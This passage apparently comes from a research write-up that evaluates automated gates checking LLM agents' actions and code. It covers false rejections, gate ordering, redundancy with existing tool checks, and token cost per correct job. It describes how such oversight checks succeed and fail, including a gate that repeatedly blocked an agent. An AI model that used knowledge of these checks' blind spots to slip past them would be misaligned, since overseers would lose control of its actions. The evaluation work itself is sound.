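The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, but the overall gain hid this. The passenger gate never blocked a valid action, yet success rose when the researchers removed it. This may be because blocking a bad action does not complete the task. On one request, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted alternative. The rise may also be due to chance, since differences of a few points are well within normal variation with the main experiment's 250 runs per condition. The audit of individual rejections is therefore more informative here than the tests that removed gates.

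Auditing rejections reveals false rejections but does not measure α. For code, a person or a trusted set of tests also has to check a sample of what the gate accepted.

The order of the gates can distort the counts as well. In the airline system, the check ended at the first rejection, so faults blocked by an earlier gate were not counted for later ones. During an audit, every gate should run on every piece of code, even after a rejection. The record then shows which gates catch the same faults. This also helps explain what happens when gates are removed, because removing either of two overlapping gates may change nothing, while removing both makes the results worse.

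A gate can also duplicate a check that exists elsewhere. Reddy and colleagues tried similar gates on a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden changes. With the gates, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance but shows no sign of a benefit. In a coding system, a gate that reruns what the compiler or the project's own tests already check is probably just as redundant.

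The same record should include cost. Program-based gates, such as the airline's, cost almost nothing to run, but generated tests and critics use tokens and cause further repairs. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, going from one critic to four added 3.1 points on Terminal-Bench and raised the total cost by a third. Whole teams of agents in the study by Samway and colleagues outperformed a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The useful figure for each gate is the cost per additional correct job, measured by running the same jobs several times with and without the gate.
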